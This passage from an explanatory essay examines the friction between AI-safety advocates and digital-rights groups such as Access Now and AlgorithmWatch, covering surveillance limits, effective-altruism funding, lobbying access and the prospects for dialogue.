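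Rights groups and safety advocates can still agree on surveillance. According to the red-lines organisers, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the American military that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance at home and for fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 the company refused to drop those limits. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to keep the same limits. But Anthropic's restrictions are its own terms, and Access Now would prefer legal limits that don't depend on a company's willingness to keep them.

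### Money and trust

Much of the money for AI safety has come from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how donations and careers can do the most good. Access Now describes the movement as "billionaire-backed" and complains about the many new advocacy organisations, often with "future" in their names. It writes that some at the fringes have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies, and that even the moderate ones take a radically utilitarian approach at odds with human rights. It also dismisses the risks they describe as science fiction that "will never materialize".

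Access Now offers no argument for its forecast of "never". The remark about eugenics is also a poor guide to what any particular organisation wants. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, people on the safety side regard such accusations as unfair because the accusations lump together distinct sets of ideas. Access Now still signed the July 2025 letter alongside The Future Society.

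AlgorithmWatch gives a more specific reason for distrust. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe a fellowship, paid for by Open Philanthropy, that placed a technology adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The funder gained access to a legislator's office, though the example doesn't show what the adviser did there or whether any bill changed. Groups with far less money can reasonably object to such access even if nobody misused it. Safety organisations could reduce the suspicion by publishing who funds them and by supporting public funding for groups that disagree with them.

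### Whether the two sides can talk

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp think dialogue fails as long as one side's method makes extinction outweigh everything else. Friendlier manners or more openness about money would not remove that obstacle. The three consider near-term and long-term concerns compatible in themselves, but they write that the longtermist framework "is designed to override the other".

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* answered a similar view in 2023. It accepts that the disagreement is real but argues that many people fit neither camp, and that dividing everyone into two groups makes destructive conflict more likely. This division also leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for the other side's concern is persuasive because it is unexpected. AlgorithmWatch came close to this role when it said that OpenAI and Anthropic were right to prioritise testing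 for chemical and biological dangers.

They also suggest how to begin. Some critics of the extinction warnings would like safety advocates to acknowledge that such talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. A sincere safety advocate would lose very little by doing so. The way advocates raise the subject matters too. The writers had heard of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The researchers may have thought this was normal debate, but the people they questioned felt interrogated.

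AlgorithmWatch's objection holds against a strict longtermist who would trade away any present protection for a slightly smaller risk of extinction, but not against everyone who works on extreme risks. AlgorithmWatch's own record shows this, since it signed the July 2025 letter with The Future Society two months before publishing the position paper. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp could reasonably answer that signing a letter together isn't a dialogue. All the signatories wanted the AI Act to apply on time, so none had to say which part of it they would give up first.
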